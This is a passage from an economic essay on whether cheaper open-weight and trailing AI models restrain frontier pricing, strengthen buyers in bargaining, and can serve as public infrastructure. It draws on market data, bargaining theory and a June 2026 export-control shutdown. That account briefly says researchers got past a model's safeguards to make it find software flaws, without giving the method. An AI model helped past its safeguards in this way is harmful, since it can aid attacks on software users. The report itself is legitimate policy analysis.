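The yardstick must also be able to take on customers who leave private firms. Richard Sexton's theoretical work on farm cooperatives (1990) found that open membership matters because a cooperative that turns newcomers away puts little competitive pressure on private firms. AI suppliers may have to turn customers away even if they don't intend to. Taboga reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. The studies of banks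 and dairies found that cooperatives affected prices more when they had a larger market share, so a yardstick with only a few customers probably has very little effect.

### What has happened to prices

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and quote prices per million tokens. Input tokens (the text a customer sends) usually cost less than output tokens (the text the model generates).

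Input prices have fallen sharply. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices going back to 2020. OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model, in February 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among models under $0.50 and about every 1.6 years among those between $0.50 and $5. Du found no clear trend above $5.

Prices would follow roughly this pattern if cheap rivals limited them for simple work but not for hard work. But part of the pattern comes from how Du defined the groups. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the top group, so prices in that group can't fall very far. The trend also explains only 19% of the variation among the cheapest models.

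Du also searches for the date when the price decline sped up and finds May 2024. That month, DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5. He concludes that competition replaced technology as the main cause. The evidence doesn't establish this, because picking the date with the strongest break makes the statistical test look more convincing than it is, and one of the events he cites is a leading company launching its own cheaper model.

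*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that open-weight releases cap the prices of closed companies even if no customer switches. It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese prices since early 2025, including for customers who never used its models. This matches the yardstick mechanism, but lower costs or competition among the closed companies could also explain the prices.

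The leading companies seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open ones in 10.5%. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any limit on the leaders therefore shows up mostly as a better model for the same money. Customers seem to have benefited in this way, because the average price they paid for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens through 2025 while the models they used got better.

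Open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, according to Demirer and colleagues. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. The gap can be much narrower near the frontier. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 much closer to its American rivals, according to Taboga's figures for July 2026. The last column shows the cost of running each model through all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is a better guide than the token price because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer.

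| Model | Weights | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 cost 29% less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than half as much as Claude Fable 5. This limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, but only loosely. The cheapest model in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed, so open weights aren't the only source of pressure on prices. The leading firms can also respond by releasing better models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out a few days after Kimi K3 and overtook it, which raises the limit again in the formula.

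### Who switches

Cheaper models can't hold down the leading firms' prices if customers ignore them, and in 2025 most customers did. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses daily usage data from OpenRouter from May to September. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by usage, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23, though open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a graduate-level science test.

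Some customers paid more for a model that scored lower. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on that science test (75% to 67%) and on a coding test (52% to 46%), and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. GPT-4.1 still had far more use. In terms of the formula, the quality gap favoured the cheaper model, so customers who compared the two must have put a value of at least $1.82 per million tokens on something the tests don't measure. Across the whole market, open models had 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. (Nagle and Yue warn that this is a correlation.)

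Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports Nagle's own explanation. Companies build systems around one model, and moving them to another is expensive. They worry about reliability, security and regulation, especially with Chinese suppliers. Some also believe, wrongly, that using an open model makes their data public. Taboga adds that a company that downloads a model's weights has no one to sue. Hospitals, banks and governments often need a supplier that will sign a contract, guarantee service and accept liability, and they will pay extra for one.

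Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save about $24.8 billion a year by switching to open models that were both cheaper and better on the tests. This is a rough figure because it extends results from a site with less than 1% of the market to all of it, and leaves out the cost of switching. They also estimate that users of open models would lose only $350 million to $1.23 billion if they had to buy the cheapest closed model of equal quality instead. This is partly because few people used open models and partly because closed companies already sold cheap small ones. But the second estimate assumes closed prices would stay the same. If closed companies raised their prices after open models disappeared, the loss would be larger, and nobody has measured by how much. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold closed prices down, though they can't rule out other explanations, such as companies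 selling below cost to drive out rivals.

Demirer and colleagues looked at which models lost users when a new one came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Customers who wanted Claude treated the older version as the closest substitute for the new one. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have added new use without taking much from other models. The study compares usage before and after each release without a control group, so other events around the same dates could have affected the results. Still, the pattern doesn't fit a market where customers move freely to whichever model offers the best quality for its price.

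*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, divides the market in two. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle expensive, valuable work, and open models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba handle large volumes of cheap work. Large price differences shift surprisingly little demand between the two. Most work doesn't need a frontier model, which leaves plenty of room for weaker ones. At the end of 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on the site came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the index that Demirer and colleagues use, when the best model scored over 0.7. On average, programmers chose the strongest models and translators the weakest.

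### The shift in 2026

Open models became much more popular in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly usage on OpenRouter at three dates, with a separate count for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
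| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The investor Tunguz reports similar results for 2026, with open-weight models accounting for 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. The earlier figures are less certain because two studies of OpenRouter data disagree. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the open share rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue estimate that it never exceeded 30% that summer.

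If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, their 69% of tokens would account for roughly a quarter of spending, up from 4% the year before. Closed models would still earn most of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, because the site is designed to make switching easy. These figures exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, people who pay for a chat subscription, and people who run a model on their own machines.

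The four US companies' closed models lost market share, but their usage grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months. Some customers have left altogether, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But the market grew so fast that the leaders still sold far more than before, so they have less reason to cut prices than companies whose sales are shrinking.

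### What investors expected

Share prices are further evidence, because investors who expected cheaper rivals to destroy the leaders' profits would have sold the leaders' shares. Taboga compares how the market responded to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and to Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell by about 3% each time, but different companies lost value.

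After R1's release, Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of chipmakers fell 9.1%, while Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell 2.1% and Meta rose 1.9%. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3's release, Nvidia fell only 4.6%. The biggest losers were two other Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu (down 35.1%) and MiniMax (down 17.1%). Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't yet publicly traded, fell 5.0% and 1.8%.

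Taboga argues that Kimi K3 gave buyers another option at the existing price, so it hurt the companies that sold the most similar products and had little else to offer. Zhipu had the best open-weight model until Moonshot released a better one. Alibaba and Tencent also publish models but make their money in other ways, and their share prices hardly fell. OpenAI and Anthropic had some protection because they sell software, service and contracts with their models.

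These are raw price changes over a few days and, as Taboga says, can't show cause. Both periods fell in earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures trade on little-used cryptocurrency exchanges. With those reservations, the pattern is bad news for a community project that hopes to sell its own general-purpose model, because it would be in Zhipu's position with less money and a weaker model.

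### Company weights or community projects?

Nearly all the price pressure traceable to open models comes from companies. The developers that Tunguz lists as having led open-model use on OpenRouter at some point are all companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent, with the American firm Arcee gaining ground. Taboga points out that such companies publish weights for strategic reasons.

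Those reasons may not last. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so the companies must be publishing for some later advantage. A company that gains the advantage, or gives up on it, can stop publishing or raise its prices. Moonshot charged over five times as much for Kimi K3 as DeepSeek had for R1. A cooperative that sells at cost to its own members has no comparable reason to raise the price, which is the best argument for a community-owned yardstick over a corporate one.

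But a cooperative that only runs other people's models is entering a crowded business. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies offering inference on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier. Nagle and Yue found that sixteen of them ran DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition among hosts already keeps the price of an open model fairly near the cost of running it, so one more host selling at cost would barely change it. Customers also don't respond very strongly to small price differences. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1% gets about 1.1% more usage of that model, even though the model is identical everywhere. The hosts' prices also already show customers what it costs to run a model of a given quality, which is one purpose of a yardstick.

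A community service can still save its own members money, and it may have more influence in a niche with few suppliers, such as the historical handwriting that READ-COOP's members transcribe. In the general market, a community-trained model would start to affect prices if companies stopped publishing weights. In the translator example, the best alternative scores 8 and costs $1. If nobody publishes anything better while the leader's model improves from 10 points to 14, the limit on the leader's price rises from $11 to $31. A free community-trained model that had improved from 5 points to 9 in the same period would lower that limit to $25.

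## Does having an alternative strengthen users and communities in bargaining?

A customer large enough to negotiate with an AI supplier can ask for more than a low price. A university might want a promise that the supplier won't train on its students' conversations, or a year's notice before it withdraws a model. Keeping a weaker model in reserve can help the university win such terms. If the university can use that model during a dispute and then return to the supplier, even a mediocre one helps. If switching means leaving the supplier for good, the model helps only when it is worth more to the university than the deal it would have won without it.

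### One negotiation, two answers

Suppose a contract between a university and an AI supplier creates a gain of $100,000 a year compared with having no contract. The gain includes everything either side values, such as payment, privacy and reliable service, and the two sides have to agree on how to divide it.

The mathematician John Nash gave the classic answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash showed that, under a few plausible conditions, they should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over those payoffs. When both sides care only about the amount, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left:

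university's share = U + (100 − U − S) ÷ 2,

where U is the university's disagreement payoff and S is the supplier's. If neither side has an alternative, both payoffs are zero and each side gets 50. Now suppose that the university runs an open-weight model on its own servers, worth 40 to it while the dispute lasts. U becomes 40, which leaves 60 to split, and the university gets 40 + 30 = 70.

The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that some alternatives work differently. For example, the university and the supplier might exchange offers, with delay hurting both equally, and normally settle at 50 each. If the university could get 40 elsewhere, but only by ending the talks for good, the supplier could ignore a threat to leave, because the university would do better by staying. Its share would remain 50. If the alternative were worth 60, the threat would be believable,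 and the supplier would have to offer 60 to keep its customer. It wouldn't need to offer more, because the university would have nowhere better to go. Economists call this the outside option principle.

| Worth of the alternative | University's share if it can use the alternative during the dispute (Nash) | University's share if using the alternative ends the relationship (outside option principle) |
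|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside option principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people bargained over a few pounds, and one person in each pair could leave with a fixed sum. Their agreements fitted the principle better than a rule that always splits the difference, though a university's lawyers may behave differently from people bargaining over such small sums.

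The two answers differ because of how much a delay hurts the university. A university that can use a substitute during talks loses only part of the benefit each month, while the supplier loses all its income from the contract, so the supplier is keener to settle. A university that can use its alternative only by leaving the talks suffers as much from the delay as the supplier does.

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky also considered cases where people settle because they fear that something outside their control will end the talks, rather than because they are impatient. In those cases, Nash's formula should include what each side would have if the talks collapsed. An alternative worth 40 can therefore raise the university's share even if the university would never choose to leave, as long as both sides think an accident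 or a government might end the talks.

### Which answer fits a trailing model

A trailing model can fit either theory, depending on how the university has set up its systems. Weights are files, so the university can keep a copy running beside the supplier's service and send it more work when talks stall and less when they end, which fits Nash's theory. But if the university has built its admissions system and student help desk around the supplier's model, and moving them would take a year, it won't move them over a dispute that might end next month. The open-weight model is then useful only if the university leaves for good, and a model worth 40 doesn't get it a better deal.

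The University of California's dispute with the journal publisher Elsevier shows how substitutes can help a customer hold out. The university broke off talks in February 2019, and Elsevier cut its access to new articles that July. Researchers managed with interlibrary loans, free copies online and older articles the university had already paid for. In March 2021 the two sides signed a contract that made the university's own articles free for anyone to read, which it had demanded from the start. No one knows what the university would have won without these substitutes, but it seems very unlikely that it would have held out for two years if its researchers had had nothing to read.

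Most AI customers never negotiate. The supplier publishes its terms, and the customer accepts them or goes elsewhere. In that case even a weak alternative matters a great deal, as it did for the translator in the pricing example. A customer whose alternative is worth 40 gets about 40, while one without an alternative gets almost nothing.

Such customers can win concessions without meeting the supplier. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic, short of compute, planned to remove Claude Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison, a software developer, credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from Kimi. This is one observer's reading, and the rival he thinks mattered most was another frontier model.

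The university's leverage also depends on the supplier's alternatives. If Anthropic is short of compute, it can sell the compute a departing university stops using to another customer. If those sales are worth 30 to Anthropic during the dispute, the university, whose own alternative is worth 40, gets 40 + (100 − 40 − 30) ÷ 2 = 55 instead of 70. A reserve model therefore gives less leverage when the frontier companies have more customers than they can serve.

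### What makes an alternative credible

An alternative has to do the buyer's work well enough. For summarising minutes or answering routine questions from students, a model a few months behind the frontier is probably worth more than half as much as the best one. If so, it passes even the stricter test of the outside option principle. For research at the limit of what models can do, such a model may be worth very little. The buyer also has to accept where the good trailing models come from. In Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, a Reuters report from June 2026, Octave Klaba, the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, calls European open models unimpressive and says that only Chinese ones remain. The telecoms company Orange plays down the danger, comparing running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and taking it home, because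 the model sends no data abroad.

The alternative also needs spare capacity when the supplier stops service. If the university's servers can handle only half its usual traffic, a model worth 40 at full capacity is worth about 20, and the university's share under Nash's solution falls from 70 to 60. A university without enough machines could rent some. According to Blick, more than ten providers, including Swisscom and Infomaniak, already offer the Swiss public model Apertus. But a crisis that cuts off one customer may cut off thousands, and they would all look for replacements at once. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that models that look like competitors may run on the same company's cloud or chips, so a buyer may lose its supplier and its backup together.

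Switching costs reduce what an alternative is worth in practice. Marciniak describes customers that have adapted their data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out how a supplier might exploit this. In his model, the supplier sells access to software developers and also competes with them through an application of its own. At first it gives the developers service as good as its own application gets, and they spend money building on its model. Once moving has become expensive, it makes their service worse, for instance by slowing responses or tightening limits on use. It stops at the point where

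value of staying = value of the alternative − cost of switching.

Put the university in the developers' place and give it an alternative worth 40. If switching costs 25, the supplier can let its service decline until it is worth only 15 to the university. If switching costs 5, the supplier has to stop at 35. Reducing the cost of switching by one point therefore protects the university exactly as much as making the reserve model one point better, and it is often easier for an institution that can't train models. (A university is also less exposed than Besanson's developers, because it doesn't compete with its supplier, which gains less by mistreating it.)

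Besanson scores switching costs from 0 to 1, giving Microsoft 0.90, Google 0.85, OpenAI 0.70 and Anthropic 0.55, but he says these values rest on judgement. He also doesn't claim to have caught a supplier behaving this way. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved compute to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity, or a change in what people were asking the model to do, would have looked the same from outside. This is also a problem for customers, who can't easily threaten to leave over a decline they can't prove.

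Besanson does report one change in a company's behaviour. Microsoft had good opportunities to steer users of its Copilot assistant towards OpenAI's models, but between September 2025 and March 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude as an option across much of the product. He attributes this to pressure from Google's Gemini and from Claude, along with scrutiny under EU law. As with Anthropic's subscriptions, the competitors that seem to have had an effect were at the frontier.

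Customers can also make switching easier with routing software such as LiteLLM, which lets a program send the same request to any of several suppliers. Besanson expects lock-in to matter less where customers use such software well. Switching may still be hard if a company has tuned its instructions or trained its staff to suit one model. Sending a tenth of ordinary work to the reserve model all year would probably help more than any clause in a contract, because staff would know how to use the model before they needed it.

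Customers that act together can share the cost of a reserve model. Suppose a model is worth 60 to a university before costs, and the staff and equipment to run it cost 40. The alternative is then worth only 20, which is too little to change the deal under the outside option principle. If ten universities share the same 40, each pays 4, the alternative is worth 56, and each university's share rises to 56. The saving would be smaller in practice because the cost of inference grows with use. A group is also harder for the supplier to replace. Anthropic could quickly resell the capacity one university gave up, but it might struggle to replace every university in a country. Schneider's Inference Cooperative shares the cost of its service among its members, but nothing suggests that it is large enough for losing them to matter to any supplier.

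### The June 2026 interruption

In June 2026 a US government order tested what alternatives AI customers had. Blick, reporting on Apertus, says Anthropic blocked Claude because of US export controls, and gives this as a reason for Switzerland to have its own model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Americans lost access to them too. Customers could still use every other Claude model.

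Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. The dates come from Anthropic's statement and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
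| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21pm Eastern time | None |
| 26 June | The government approves some US organisations | Mythos 5: those organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | No change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software. Its order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers on partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock also lost access, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

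Customers of Fable 5 were therefore without it for nearly three weeks. Some American users of Mythos 5 got it back after two weeks. The Commerce Department's approval letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, listed the approved organisations in an annex and also allowed their foreign employees to use the model. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the original order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

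The easiest fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model from the same company. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that firms which had built Fable 5 into their systems could face interruptions, especially if their software switched automatically to the newest model. It advised them to find and reroute every connection to Fable 5. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing the broadcaster TV 2 Denmark, says European public authorities had already been using the models, and a hospital or municipality can't easily replace one overnight. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations can have come to depend on it in that time, and most could return to what they had used the week before. If the order had covered every Claude model, the harm would have been much greater.

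Switching to another American supplier wouldn't have been safe either. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI was limiting its launch of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, though OpenAI said such oversight shouldn't become the norm. A buyer more afraid of the US government than of Anthropic needed a model it could run itself, or at least one from a supplier outside American control.

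Access came back because Anthropic reached an agreement with the government. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Customers had no part in those talks, and an alternative could only soften the effect on them. Alternatives may have influenced the government in one way. According to NDTV Profit, critics of the shutdown argued that it gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. Officials who took that argument seriously would have had a reason to lift the ban, but nobody has shown that the argument affected the decision.

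### Did buyers change course?

Some large European companies had alternatives before the restrictions. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Reuters that they used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models, according to Zawya. Siemens named DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among its models. ChapsVision said sovereignty meant having a credible alternative ready in case somebody cut off a key service, which is very close to the economists' idea of an alternative that works during a dispute. Reuters reported that the restrictions were making such companies spread their risk faster.

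Digital Today, relaying CNBC, also reported signs that companies were reconsidering their reliance on closed models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found less change. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of control over their AI. The article cites agreements that the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica signed with Google Cloud, but both were signed in May, before the order. The fall in closed models' share of use on OpenRouter doesn't settle the question, because it covers the whole first half of the year. On this evidence, the interruption strengthened the resolve of companies that already had alternatives, but there is little sign that it persuaded many others to change.

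Governments reacted by trying to bargain together. Five days after the order, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" that would restore their countries' access, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Fortune (2026) mentions a proposal to pool compute through a consortium. The European Commission had already published a plan to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI nine days before the order. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, told Fortune that Europe had always known about its dependence but had "never really felt" it.

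The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a disagreement among European researchers about what kind of bargaining power to seek. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said Europe needed several providers, because nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights. His colleague Jonas Geiping pointed out that Europe lacked the data centres and the electricity. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute didn't think Europe could compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts and using data centre investments and credible trade threats as leverage.

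Nash's formula covers both Röttger's proposal and Rieck's. Building an alternative raises the buyer's disagreement payoff, while a trade threat lowers the supplier's. If the supplier would lose 20 in a dispute, S is −20, and a buyer with no AI of its own gets (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60, the same as it would get with a reserve model worth 20. The European Union can threaten to restrict a market of 450 million people, but a cooperative can threaten little more than to leave. In practice, small groups can either keep a reserve model or join with others.

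### Bargaining over data

Communities may also control data that AI companies need. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and let trusted organisations negotiate over it, somewhat as trade unions do. These organisations could demand payment, limits on how a company uses models trained on the data, and reports on that use.

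Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the price of information towards zero. Writers and researchers have been able to earn a living partly because copyright slows copying, and partly because extracting insights from a large body of text is hard work. AI does much of that work cheaply, and it can use the ideas in a text without reproducing the protected wording. Vincent and colleagues therefore expect the profits to go to whoever has the most money to act on the information. They worry about an extreme version, a "capital singularity", in which a few actors, or even one, control most wealth and information.

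They don't think publishing data or models openly would prevent this. Open data is available to everyone, but the richest users can do the most with it. Open models may stay behind the frontier, and making money from them also takes capital. They want an alternative to both secrecy and publication, in which a representative holds the data for a large group and releases it cautiously on agreed terms.

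The plan faces practical obstacles. Sellers who agree on terms together can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to state that data coalitions are legal. They concede that a coalition could grow into a harmful labour cartel. Members need better methods of estimating how much their data improves a model, or they can't judge an offer. They also have to stop companies from copying the data from public websites or otherwise training on it without negotiating. The position paper doesn't test the plan on a working coalition.

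A hypothetical coalition of publishers illustrates how much those obstacles matter. Suppose access to its archive would create a joint gain of 100 for the coalition and an AI company, but the company could get 80 of this by collecting copies from the web. If they split the remaining 20 evenly, the coalition gets 10. If the coalition builds a service on its archive with a trailing model, and the service earns 10 during the dispute, its share rises to 15. If it instead blocks most of the copying, so that the company's fallback is worth only 20, its share rises to 40. In this example, the coalition would gain far more by controlling its data than by having its own AI.

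The Writers Guild of America won limits on AI without having an AI system. Its members went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the resulting contract stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-written text as source material for a script. The guild didn't win a ban on training AI with its members' existing scripts. The studios needed new scripts and couldn't get them elsewhere, but anyone with copies of the old ones could train on them. Data coalitions probably also have more power over future material, such as news reports or laboratory results, than over anything already public.

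Having their own system would still help data holders. They could earn something from their data during a long dispute, as a cooperative like READ-COOP already can with its members' manuscripts. A coalition could also estimate what its data is worth by training a small model with and without it and comparing the results. The estimate might not hold for a frontier model trained on far more text, but negotiators would have their own figure to compare with the company's.

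This strategy conflicts with fully open AI. Fully open models come with their training data, so if a coalition gives its archive to such a project, the leading companies can download it too, and the coalition has nothing left to sell. Vincent and colleagues suggest a compromise: coalitions would contribute to a commons under licences that deny free use only to the market leaders. A community project could then train on the data while a company like OpenAI would still have to negotiate, provided the coalition could find out when a leader had used the data without a deal.

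## What can trailing models provide as public infrastructure, and whom does it depend on?

A reserve model is useful to a university or hospital only if somebody keeps it running. Cooperatives, nonprofits and public bodies now run trailing models for translation, research and private chat, and for many of these jobs being a year or two behind does little harm. These services give their users some protection against losing access to the leading companies' models. How much depends on the services' own suppliers, which include Nvidia for chips, Amazon for servers and Chinese companies for model weights.

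### Why a download isn't a service

Free software spread because anyone could copy a program at almost no cost and run it on an ordinary computer. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that large AI models won't spread in the same way. Copying the weights is cheap, but every answer takes time on expensive chips, and engineers have to keep the service secure and available. They call weights without this support "inert", and compare them to a free library that has grown so large that readers can't find anything without hiring a private guide.

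Research funders sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference. A raw model also needs post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, and companies usually keep their best methods for this private. Somebody then has to keep updating the model, but each of the many hosts of an open model sees only its own users' questions, and nobody combines this feedback to guide the updates.

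Tan and colleagues want governments, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits to host and maintain open models for anyone to use, with public money for inference and post-training as well as training. According to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Joshua Tan is product lead of a service that does this, so he has a stake in the proposal. Tan and colleagues answer several objections, two of which matter most here.

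One objection is that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that hosts can change their terms or close. This reply is weak for a popular model like DeepSeek-V3, which had sixteen hosts on OpenRouter, because customers could switch hosts. It is stronger for models that few companies have a reason to host. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that none of the public laboratories it describes run a production service for the models they publish. AWS has an interest in saying so because it sells the servers for such services, but Public AI, the nonprofit that runs Tan's service, gives much the same account.

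Critics also say that governments are bad at running technology projects. Tan and colleagues point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as counterexamples. All three succeeded, but unlike a public chat service, none had to keep up with a private rival that released a better product every few months.

The better evidence for their argument comes from organisations that have tried to use open models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reports that 79% of developers adding AI to their products use open models, but only 53% of teams reach a working product. Cost, security, integration and maintenance stop the others. In September 2026 Mozilla and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, began building a free package that small businesses, charities and government offices could install on their own machines. The project started with $5 million and has the Canadian government's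 support. The partners expect to publish working versions within six months.

### What exists, and who uses it

The Swiss model Apertus has the most documented users of any public project. A year after its launch in September 2025, people had downloaded it more than four million times, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times without using it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knows of at least 70 deployments by outsiders and more than a hundred adapted versions. There may be more, since nobody has to report using an open model.

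The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate its administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and needs both accuracy and strong data protection. Artificialy, a local AI company, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's four national languages. This is a supplier's opinion, since the company builds products on the model and relies on internal tests, though it says it uses Apertus on merit. The public programme AI Singapore has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, and the Swiss university EPFL has used it in a framework for building medical AI.

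Other users have been less impressed, and some called the model unusable soon after its launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information, but it still trailed commercial models on faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer. Liip hadn't used it for any client when Swissinfo reported in autumn 2026. Lavrovsky says the team meant Apertus to be a foundation for others to build on, and concedes it is unclear how much practical value people are getting from it.

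Most people need somebody else to run Apertus for them. Public AI's Inference Utility, a free chat website with a service for developers, opened the day Apertus launched. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that national supercomputing centres can't serve the public around the clock and have no product to offer ordinary users. At launch the site also offered a public model from Singapore, and it has since added Spanish models and the European model EuroLLM. Public AI counted more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in its first week, but launch-week figures are weak evidence of how many people stayed.

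Donated computing time and advertising subsidies initially supported the free service, and Public AI hoped that governments and institutions would eventually fund it. According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026), Amazon supplied 24 graphics chips in Zurich for the launch through about $124,000 of credits over three months. The team planned for about 2,500 people using the service at once, half the peak it attributes to Meta's Llama 3 launch. The credits lasted longer than expected because the engineers kept the chips busy.

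The Inference Cooperative, which Schneider started in autumn 2026, works on a much smaller scale. According to the cooperative's *AI, governed together*, members choose what to pay, from $5 a month, and all get the same $15 monthly credit for chat and software use. They can pick models that run in encrypted enclaves, where even the cooperative can't read the messages, models that run on renewable power, or models from public developers. Schneider's first charter gave him all the power but had to change once there were 50 members. That took about a month, and the new charter lets members adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager.

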